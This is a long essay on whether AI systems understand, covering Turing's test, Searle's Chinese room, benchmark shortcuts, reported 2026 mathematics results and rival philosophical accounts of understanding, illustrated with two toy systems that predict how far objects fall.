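# How evidence about AI capabilities should bear on disputes about machine understanding

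## The dispute and the machines it is about

Computer systems now translate between languages, write software, converse on almost any subject and prove theorems. Whether any of them understands what it is doing is a further question, and philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have argued over it since the first digital computers. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) point out in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that how far people can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases or look after the elderly depends partly on how those machines understand the world.

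Two people can watch an AI system sit an algebra exam, agree on every answer it gave and on how well it will do next week, and still disagree about whether it understands algebra. One may think that understanding algebra is just being able to do this sort of thing reliably. The other may think that it requires something beyond the answers, such as the right kind of inner model or some contact with the things the symbols stand for, and that the answers are at best a sign of it. A second exam might not resolve their disagreement. But exams are surely relevant, since teachers reasonably use them every day to find out what pupils understand.

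So the difficult step is judging from a capability whether a system understands. A capability here is something a tester can show that the system does at a stated rate.

### From Turing's game to hand-written programs

The idea that conversation reveals a mind is much older than computers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes. In the seventeenth century, he granted that a machine might utter words but found it inconceivable that one could arrange them into a sensible reply to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

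Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, turned this into a test. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he dismissed the question "can machines think?" as too vague to be worth discussing and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, so the interrogator can judge only what they say. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

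Turing also addressed the complaint that a machine might produce fine words without any thought or feeling behind them. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the examiner asks the machine why it chose one phrase over another and whether a different one would scan. Examiners already use this method to tell whether a student understands the material or has only memorized the words. If the machine's replies held up, Turing expected most people to drop the complaint rather than conclude that they could know of no mind but their own. He replaced a question that nobody knew how to settle with one that people could settle in an afternoon of typing, but he did not prove that passing the game amounts to thinking. Much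 of the later argument is about what the new question leaves out.

For the next three decades, programs ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Many were based on the theory that the mind manipulates symbols, which are internal tokens that stand for objects, events or relations. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote the theory's boldest statement, a 1976 claim by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". SOAR, a 1987 program that explicitly stored symbols in long-term and short-term memory and operated on them, became one of the most influential models of human cognition in this tradition.

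Some of these programs conversed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, looked for keywords in a typed sentence and turned the sentence into a question, as a psychotherapist might. The program was very simple, but people still believed that it understood them. Researchers have since used the term "Eliza effect" for the habit of seeing a mind behind humanlike text. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU carried out typed instructions about a simulated table of blocks and answered questions about what it had done and why. Roger Schank and his students at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories using stored outlines of ordinary events, such as a meal in a restaurant. Schank's programs were the immediate target of John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment meant to show that no program is enough for understanding.

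All of these systems broke down quickly outside their small domains. As long as they did, a sceptic could deny that they understood without saying whether the problem was their poor performance or something that good performance would not fix.

### How engineers make a language model, and how researchers study one

Language models pulled the two objections apart. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large array of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Nobody writes its rules. Engineers start with an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common method, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network reads a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next:

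P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token, and an algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats this step over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Its main mechanism, attention, refines the network's representation of each token with information from the other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class".

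This first stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Engineers then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. For so-called reasoning models, they add training that rewards writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Mathematics suits this training well because a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

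Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that if a system learned to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The inference ignores the later training, and it assumes that the training objective fully describes what the system learned to do to meet it. The objective may well limit what a model can learn, and some of those limits have mathematical proofs. But for most capacities, somebody has to examine the trained network, and there are two main ways to do so.

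A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, which researchers can use to compare systems. Its persistent weakness is that a system may find a shortcut, a way of getting right answers without the capacity the test was meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which the system reads a short argument (felons should be allowed to vote, and a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose citizenship rights for life) and picks which of two statements fits with it, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the questions to remove that clue, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. A benchmark can also underestimate a system, which may fail for some incidental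 reason at a task it has the capacity to do.

The other way is interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents and what that activity causes. Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can try to detect from the network's internal activity whether the subject is plural. Success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so researchers also change the activity and observe the effect. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment that erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity and made its verb agreement worse, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

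### The two camps in 2022

When Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate, the leading systems were models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They report that, until shortly before then, AI researchers had generally agreed that their machines did not understand the data they processed, and had treated the machines' brittleness (odd errors and poor generalisation) as a key sign of this. The new models divided the field. In a 2022 poll of 480 language-technology researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

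Those who thought the models understood language, or soon would, relied mostly on performance. The models wrote convincing prose, and PaLM often equalled or beat people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Performance also kept improving as the networks and their training data grew, which led some to think that increasing their size would be enough to produce understanding. Conversations with LaMDA convinced Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, that such systems really do understand a wide range of concepts. Others argued that if the meaning of a word lies in its role among other words and concepts, a system that learns those roles from text has learned an important part of the meaning.

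The opposing camp agreed that the models were fluent but denied that this showed much about understanding. They held that the models had learned the form of language from text, but not its meaning. On this view, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without understanding it, because understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation rather than with other words, and the model has never had the sensation. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. Another scholar thought "intelligence" was the wrong category, because a language model is a store of human knowledge and so is more like a library than a reader. To this camp, people who saw understanding in the models were showing the Eliza effect on a larger scale.

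Mitchell and Krakauer leaned towards the sceptics' view of the models of the day. They describe human understanding as resting on concepts, by which they mean compact mental models of causes and effects that people build from little data and can use to predict, explain, imagine alternatives and intervene. They found these abilities lacking in the machines, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest. But they left three possibilities open. Talk of understanding in such systems may be a category error. The networks may form something like human concepts. Or they may form none, but their vast stock of correlations may eventually give them the same abilities, in which case one might speak of a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

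Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that, at the scale of these models, any test might contain subtle correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. This is a sound warning about particular tests, and BERT's collapse supports it. As a general claim it is much stronger, because it would rule out every future score as evidence in advance, whether or not the score favoured the sceptic. They also called for new benchmarks and for methods of probing the mechanisms inside the models.

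### What the machines could do by late 2026

The camps of 2022 relied on evidence that is now very old. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, about 75 years after he proposed it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI-specific software and 62.7% on the neutral setup.

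The pace of progress is clearest in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems on which children between nine and twelve scored 60%. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems. Most of the contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research question and then turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. This account comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, which puts the best score at launch at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*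 (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, a difference of less than one problem. Epoch AI suggested on its website at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lasted fourteen months. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that some model has solved each problem at least once.

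The two ends of the range come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected twelve of the original problems and removed seven, so some early models may have lost points to mistakes in the test. Those mistakes cannot explain much of the rise, because all models together had solved only three problems at launch, which is about 10% even if only the 31 problems that needed no repair are counted. The 97.6% is also OpenAI's own figure, and OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this earlier model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not. Leaked answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small.

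For the question of understanding, how the models reached their answers matters more than how many they got right. FrontierMath grades only the final answer. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes an early warning from the benchmark's creators that a correct answer did not imply correct reasoning, and that on one problem a few simple simulations were enough for a good guess. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, similarly said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own. That is one mathematician's judgement of one solution, but it bears on understanding because it concerns how the model reached its answer.

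In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Astra solved two (3%). Still, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao (2026), granted in September that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. They did so in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that sharply criticised how AI companies were going about mathematics.

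The newest claims go further and are less well verified. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean. When Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had reported checking that the statement the code proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge said that Claude had supplied key steps and that he did not yet fully understand them.

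If the proof is correct, there is still the question of whether anything understands it. Lean accepts every step, but hardly anyone would say that Lean understands number theory. Claude found steps that an expert could not yet follow, which is much more than checking them. Even so, a sceptic from 2022 could repeat the same argument about form and meaning without contradicting the proof. But the proof would be strong evidence against a different sceptic's claim that such systems would never do more than recombine what they had read.

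That contrast raises the question of which positions in the dispute could be strengthened or weakened by advances like these, and which would stand whatever a machine did. For positions that could be, a further question is how far a new result should change a reasonable person's belief, since a machine can reach right answers in more than one way. And if scores alone will not settle the matter, both camps need to say what behavior or internal processes would count as evidence for or against understanding.

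## What "understanding" can mean when it is said of a machine

Whether a result is evidence of understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers agree on little about that beyond a starting point, which is that understanding involves connections while knowledge can come in isolated pieces. Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with understanding, which usually takes more work and concerns things with connected parts, such as quantum mechanics or a civil war. Even understanding why a cup of coffee spilled means connecting the spill with something else, such as a knee that bumped the table.

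Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp such connections. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, offer a framework for stating claims about machine understanding precisely enough to check, without trying to settle that disagreement. Every such claim has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is what it does or does not understand. The question "Do language models understand language?" leaves all three parts open. S could be a single model or every model of that design. T could be the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax. "Understands" could mean any of several relations between S and T, which an account of understanding has to specify.

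### Two machines that predict a fall

To show how much depends on the account, Chen and colleagues imagine two very simple systems. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a table of measurements: somebody recorded how far a real object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on, and the system returns the matching entry. EQUATION stores no measurements. It computes

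d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so it is slightly wrong about real objects, whereas LOOK-UP's measurements already include the effect of the air. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

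Two imaginary scientists accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, because it scored higher and scoring well is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode regards the scores as indirect evidence at best, and thinks EQUATION has the deeper understanding because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time.

Now suppose somebody asks about a fall of 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table. LOOK-UP fails, but EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which is roughly right for a small, heavy object. The table has answers only for times that somebody measured, whereas the formula contains the relation between time and distance (twice the time, four times the distance), which also holds at times nobody has measured. The 83% does not reflect this difference if most of the test questions are about times in the table. An engineer could program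 LOOK-UP to estimate missing values from neighbouring entries, but it would then be a different machine, with a built-in assumption about how distance changes between measurements.

### Understanding as an ability

On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use. Others have extended this idea to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* applies this approach to language models. It contrasts understanding with memorization and treats flexibility as the mark of understanding. A flexible system can adapt by itself to new inputs and tasks,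 as it must in a conversation that keeps changing the subject. The paper was written in the time of BERT and GPT-3, and it concluded that such models did not yet understand language but were surprisingly close.

*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) gives a more exact definition, by which a model functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, computers have understood chess for years, since the best programs beat every human player. The definition applies to one task at a time and, unlike the Wittgensteinian account, does not require flexibility.

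Which system an ability-based account favours depends on which ability is relevant. LOOK-UP is better at answering the questions on that one test, but EQUATION is better at predicting falls in general, because it can handle 2.5 seconds and any other time. AI researchers usually have the general ability in mind. They test systems on cases not in the training data and often treat failure there as a failure of understanding.

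The hard case for this account is two systems that behave alike. Suppose that testers ask only about times in the table, for objects on which air resistance has almost no effect. LOOK-UP and EQUATION then give the same answers, though LOOK-UP retrieves them and EQUATION works them out. A defender of the account can reply that the two still differ in what they *would* do if asked about 2.5 seconds. (Ned Block imagined a table with no such gap, though Goldstein and Stanovsky object that any finite memory must have gaps, because a language allows infinitely many meaningful texts.) The reply seems right, but it means that understanding consists partly in answers to questions that nobody has asked. Testers have to infer those answers from the ones they observe. Chen and colleagues ask whether good predictions in a vacuum would justify crediting EQUATION with some understanding of falling objects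 in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Looking inside the system may help to decide, so even someone who thinks that only abilities matter can have good reason to study mechanisms.

### Understanding as having the right model

On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation or procedure. AI researchers often describe this as having a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. A world model of a disease's spread might preserve where people are relative to one another and who can infect whom. Researchers who disagree about machines can share this account. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two of them. Yann LeCun suggested in 2022 that people and animals may outdo machines because they learn models of how the world works. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models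 build such models too, and so "to some extent, they do understand the world".

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the right model in more detail. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the target, and that model must track the property in question without merely memorising it. Stable links must connect the model's terms to things in the target, and the system must be able to use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. LOOK-UP only memorises, so it fails these conditions, but EQUATION meets them for the distance of a fall because its formula is the model, t and d stand for seconds and metres, and the calculation derives d from t.

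Freeborn makes the idea of memorising precise with a measure called minimum description length. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever somebody must still write down to recover the data once they have the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

To record a thousand measured falls, LOOK-UP needs a thousand entries, so it saves no space, and another thousand measurements would double its size. EQUATION needs one short equation plus a list of small corrections for air resistance, which take less space to write than the full distances. The equation stays the same length however many measurements are added.

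Compression is not enough for understanding, though. An image classifier that relies on the background of a picture has also compressed its training data, but its shortcut will stop working when the background changes. Understanding also requires that the pattern belong to the thing being understood and hold in new data.

A model-based account also faces a hard case. Imagine a student who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, although a scan shows that their brain encodes information corresponding to it. The student has the right representation but isn't guided by it, and most people would hesitate to say that the student understands the law. Freeborn avoids counting such cases as understanding by requiring that the system can use its model. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, that makes his account a hybrid of the two. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of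 AI Understanding*, similarly require that an AI model have sound internal mechanisms, that it use them reliably and correctly, and that they control its output.

Queloz and Beckmann's main reason for looking at mechanisms is practical. A doctor, for example, might consult an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis, but it could have used shortcuts to do so. The doctor could check how it did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is still trying to find out. They conclude that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can justify trusting it on a new one.

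This is a good argument for examining the mechanism, but it does not prove that understanding consists in the mechanism. Dr Benchmark could accept every step and look inside the model only to predict what it will do.

### Constituting understanding and indicating it

A fact constitutes understanding if understanding consists in it, and indicates understanding if it only makes understanding more probable. For example, a raised body temperature constitutes a fever, while a hot forehead only indicates one. Chen and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over machines is unproductive because people present evidence without saying whether they take it to constitute understanding or only to indicate it.

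A benchmark score could constitute understanding only on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, it can at most indicate that the system has the right model. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against trying to design a separate benchmark for each account, because every benchmark measures performance. Finding the right structure at work inside a system would count as finding understanding, or part of it, on a model-based account, but only as evidence of how the system will perform on an ability-based one.

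Even on an ability-based account, a test score is usually evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself. A researcher who gives a system a hundred reasoning puzzles usually uses them as a sample to measure a more general ability. The score is weaker evidence of that ability if developers have tuned the system to that particular test, which they have a strong incentive to do.

The distinction affects when each researcher can stop investigating. Before anyone opens the two machines, Dr Decode should take the scores seriously, because a system that predicts falls well is more likely to contain a law of falling than one that predicts them badly. After seeing the table inside LOOK-UP, Dr Decode can ignore the 83% score. Dr Benchmark may find the table interesting but will still want to know how LOOK-UP performs at 2.5 seconds.

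### The history requirement

Some philosophers think the right ability or model counts as understanding only if it came about through the right causal contact with the target. Chen and colleagues call this an etiology-based requirement and treat it as something that could be added to an ability-based or model-based account, rather than as a rival to them.

An image classifier might label a photograph "class 949". Researchers can find out which features of an image trigger the label and which pictures receive it. But on one view, it is a label for strawberries because the training photographs were of strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. Names seem to work similarly. When somebody today says "Napoleon", the word refers to a particular man because a chain of earlier speakers leads back to him.

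Philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute how the history requirement applies to a model trained on text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains his argument, words must at some point connect with something outside language, such as perception or action. Some philosophers reply that a language model already has such a connection, because people who had seen and eaten strawberries wrote some of the text it learned from. People today are likewise connected to Napoleon through others, since none of them has met him. Critics answer that the connection must run through senses and movement, or through an intention to communicate. Accepting the history requirement therefore does not by itself rule out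 understanding in language models, because people who accept it can still disagree about how indirect the contact may be.

The hard case is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never dealt with another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Does it understand Alex B.? Its model and abilities are the same for both women. Anyone who says it understands only Alex is treating history as part of understanding. This is quite a natural answer about a person, but it makes understanding depend on a difference that no examination of the system as it is now could detect.

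LOOK-UP does well on the history requirement, since its entries come from real objects that fell through real air. But its contact is only with those particular falls, so crediting it with understanding gravity would be generous. Chen and colleagues leave EQUATION's origin open, but think its success is good evidence that real measurements shaped it somehow. If a programmer had typed the formula by accident, someone who insists on the history requirement would have to deny that EQUATION understands anything, even though it would make the same predictions.

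A model's history and its ability can also support different conclusions about whether it understands. Developers sometimes train models on data that other models generated, which can improve performance while making the models' contact with the world more remote. When developers repeat this over several generations of models, though, performance can collapse as the connection with the original data disappears.

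### The experience requirement

The last requirement that can be added is conscious experience of the relevant kind. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, even if she can define the word. Understanding a grieving person may likewise require some acquaintance with what grief is like. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits present systems with functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

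Goldstein and Stanovsky devised a case to separate people who think understanding requires consciousness from people who do not. Z is a chatbot that runs on ordinary hardware, with code and training data that anyone can inspect. It does at least as well as people on every language test that anyone has devised or ever will, apparently without experiencing anything. Someone who thinks Z understands has a functional notion of understanding. Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that anyone who denies that Z understands must regard consciousness as a condition, since nothing else distinguishes Z from a person.

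They also claim that this question lies behind the whole debate about language models, which seems too strong. Dr Decode can deny that LOOK-UP understands falling objects without having any opinion about consciousness. They reply to this kind of objection that a system which relied on shortcuts or a table would fail some test, and Z never fails. That may be true of Z, but real systems do fail tests, so we have reasons unrelated to experience for doubting that they understand.

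The experience requirement does not help to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since presumably neither experiences anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that even for love, experience may be a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps a person has to have loved to build a good internal model of love, but the understanding would be the model itself. It would then be an open question whether a machine could acquire the same model in another way.

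Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are very good at producing that feeling. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2017) defends a different role for consciousness, arguing that grasping an idea should be explained by conscious experience rather than by the inferences a person can draw from the idea.

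An example from Chen and colleagues makes this view attractive. Many people know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give them a deeper understanding of that fact. De Regt's point about the feeling of insight does not apply to this example, which concerns awareness of the sizes themselves. But seeing the two objects probably also helps people guess related sizes more accurately, so what they gain might be an ability.

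### Degrees of understanding, and models that are false

Nearly everyone in this literature agrees that understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of the planets' past positions and could estimate the positions in between, which gave him a little understanding. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from a simple model in which planets move in ellipses around the Sun. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss went deeper still, explaining why the force weakens this way by describing a field that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space.

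Depending on the account, one system's understanding could be deeper than another's because it involves more basic principles, a wider range of successes, closer contact with the target or richer experience. *Explicating objectual understanding* measures understanding by how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory answers to the facts and how justified their commitment to it is. It also includes a threshold for saying outright that someone understands. Two people could therefore agree on how much a machine understands but disagree about whether it understands, because they set the threshold in different places.

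Whether understanding must be true is more contentious. EQUATION's formula is strictly false of every object that falls through air, whereas LOOK-UP's entries are correct. Some philosophers hold that false but simplified models, such as a frictionless surface or a perfectly rational buyer, can give real understanding. Others reply that such models help only because of what they get right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes moderate positions between these. Either side could credit EQUATION with some understanding, since the formula is right about how gravity makes distance depend on time. So a few errors in a network's internal model do not show that it understands nothing. De Regt requires neither truth nor awareness for understanding. According to Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, this has allowed him and his colleagues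 to start work on a common benchmark of understanding for people and machines.

### Which system the claim is about

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might specify S:

- A base system is a kind of technique or design. "Do transformer language models understand language?" is a question about a base system.
- A trained system is a particular product of training, as in "Does GPT-3.5 understand English?"
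- An embedded system is a trained system with access to something else while it runs, such as the internet, a calculator or a person's guidance. One can ask whether GPT-4 understands logic problems when a person prompts it to reason in steps.
- A distributed system is the whole combination. One can ask whether GPT-4 and the person who prompts it understand logic problems together, even if neither does alone.

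People invite the same questions. A scientific community may understand something that none of its members fully understands.

Confusing the levels leads to bad inferences. One trained model's success at a task disproves the claim that models of its design cannot do it, but one model's failure does not prove that claim, since another of the same design may succeed. At the embedded level, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 when the same model was run with different software around it, so it is misleading to treat either as the score of the model alone. Many commercial products also pass a user's question to one of several models, and outsiders may be unable to tell which one answered.

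Queloz and Beckmann raise a difficulty that remains even when everyone agrees on which system is being discussed. They compare a language model to a jury that sits in relays. Each morning new jurors, some expert and some careless, read some of the notes left by earlier jurors and add their own. The jury returns one verdict, but no juror has grasped the whole case. A language model similarly contains many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which read from and write to a shared store of information before the model gives a single answer. We can usually infer that a person who explains a subject well will also reason well about it, but this inference is risky for a language model because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the reasoning. A claim about what a model understands may therefore need to be narrower than a similar claim about a person.

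### From a result to a claim

The framework yields a five-step procedure. The first step is to specify the system, S, and the second is to specify the target of understanding, T. The third is to choose an account of understanding and any added requirements. The fourth is to check that the evidence fits both the account and the scope of the claim, and to narrow the claim if it does not. The fifth is to state whether S understands T.

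Consider the claim that AI now understands mathematics, on the strength of FrontierMath Tier 4.

1. The system is GPT-6 Astra, with whatever tools it had during the test, rather than AI in general.
2. The target is at most the kind of research problem whose answer a computer can check, since the test contained no others.
3. Suppose that the account is ability-based, with no added requirements.
4. Astra's near-perfect score is then the right type of evidence, but a test of final answers cannot support a claim about proofs, and Astra's failure on nearly all the open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* is a reason not to extend the claim to mathematical research as a whole.
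5. What remains is that Astra has a high degree of understanding of problems of this kind, in the sense of being able to solve them.

On a model-based account, the fourth step would be different. The score would be indirect evidence of understanding, and Jay Pantone's remark that Astra's solution resembled his own would be more directly relevant.

The appropriate account of understanding may depend on what the system is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability matters most for a tool, while internal models matter most for a system that scientists study to learn about chess or human thought. For a therapist or companion, history and experience plausibly matter more.

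The table shows which facts are relevant to understanding on each account. The entries for history and experience cover only the requirement that each account adds, so a system that meets it also needs the right ability or model to count as understanding. A fact marked "irrelevant" is not part of what understanding is on that account, though it may still be useful evidence.

| Account or requirement | What would count for understanding | What would count against it | What is irrelevant in itself |
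|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-based account | Success over a wide range of cases, including new ones such as a fall of 2.5 seconds | Failure on new cases of the same kind, unless something incidental caused it | How the system arrives at its answers |
| Model-based account | An internal representation or procedure that matches the structure of the target and guides the output | A table of stored answers, a shortcut, or a correct model that has no effect on the output | The score on a test |
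| History requirement | Contact with the target through training or use, perhaps by way of other people | No contact with the target, or an ability that arose by accident | Any present feature that the system could equally have had without the contact |
| Experience requirement | Conscious experience of the relevant kind | The absence of such experience | Any performance that a system without experience could equally give |

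## Arguments that no performance could answer

Some of the best-known arguments against machine understanding suppose that the machine performs perfectly. Their conclusions are therefore insulated claims, meaning that no performance by a machine would contradict them. New capabilities may still matter indirectly, by casting doubt on a premise.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the Chinese room to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was Roger Schank's story programs, which some people credited with real understanding. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, such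 a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so.

Searle imagined himself in the computer's place. He is alone in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing back certain symbols in response to others. He does not know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. To people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand the Chinese stories either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

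Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered steps:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape and never by meaning.
2. Minds have contents. Someone who thinks about the last presidential election is thinking about something, and not just running words through their head.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Having symbols and rules for manipulating them is not enough to know what the symbols mean.
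4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third step. He concludes only that running the right program is not enough to make a machine think. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he left open that somebody might build a thinking machine out of silicon. So these steps alone do not show that a language model understands nothing. That requires the further claim that nothing else about the computer, such as its physical workings, produces understanding. Searle held that brains produce understanding through specific biological causes and that any other machine would need equivalent causal powers, but he admitted that science was largely ignorant of how brains do it.

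None of the premises is about how well the machine performs. Replacing Schank's programs with GPT-6 Astra improves the room's answers, but Searle already assumed they were perfect.

Searle did agree that if we met a robot that behaved just like a person, it would be rational to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would lose that reason once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. We know from the start that a computer's behaviour is produced this way, so a new benchmark record should not move anyone who accepts his argument.

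### The systems reply and the robot reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a shorter version of the argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Many critics respond by asking which system is supposed to understand Chinese.

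According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that a certain symbol meant "hamburger". Searle added that anyone who credits the system with understanding because of its answers is assuming what is in dispute. By that standard, he thought, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

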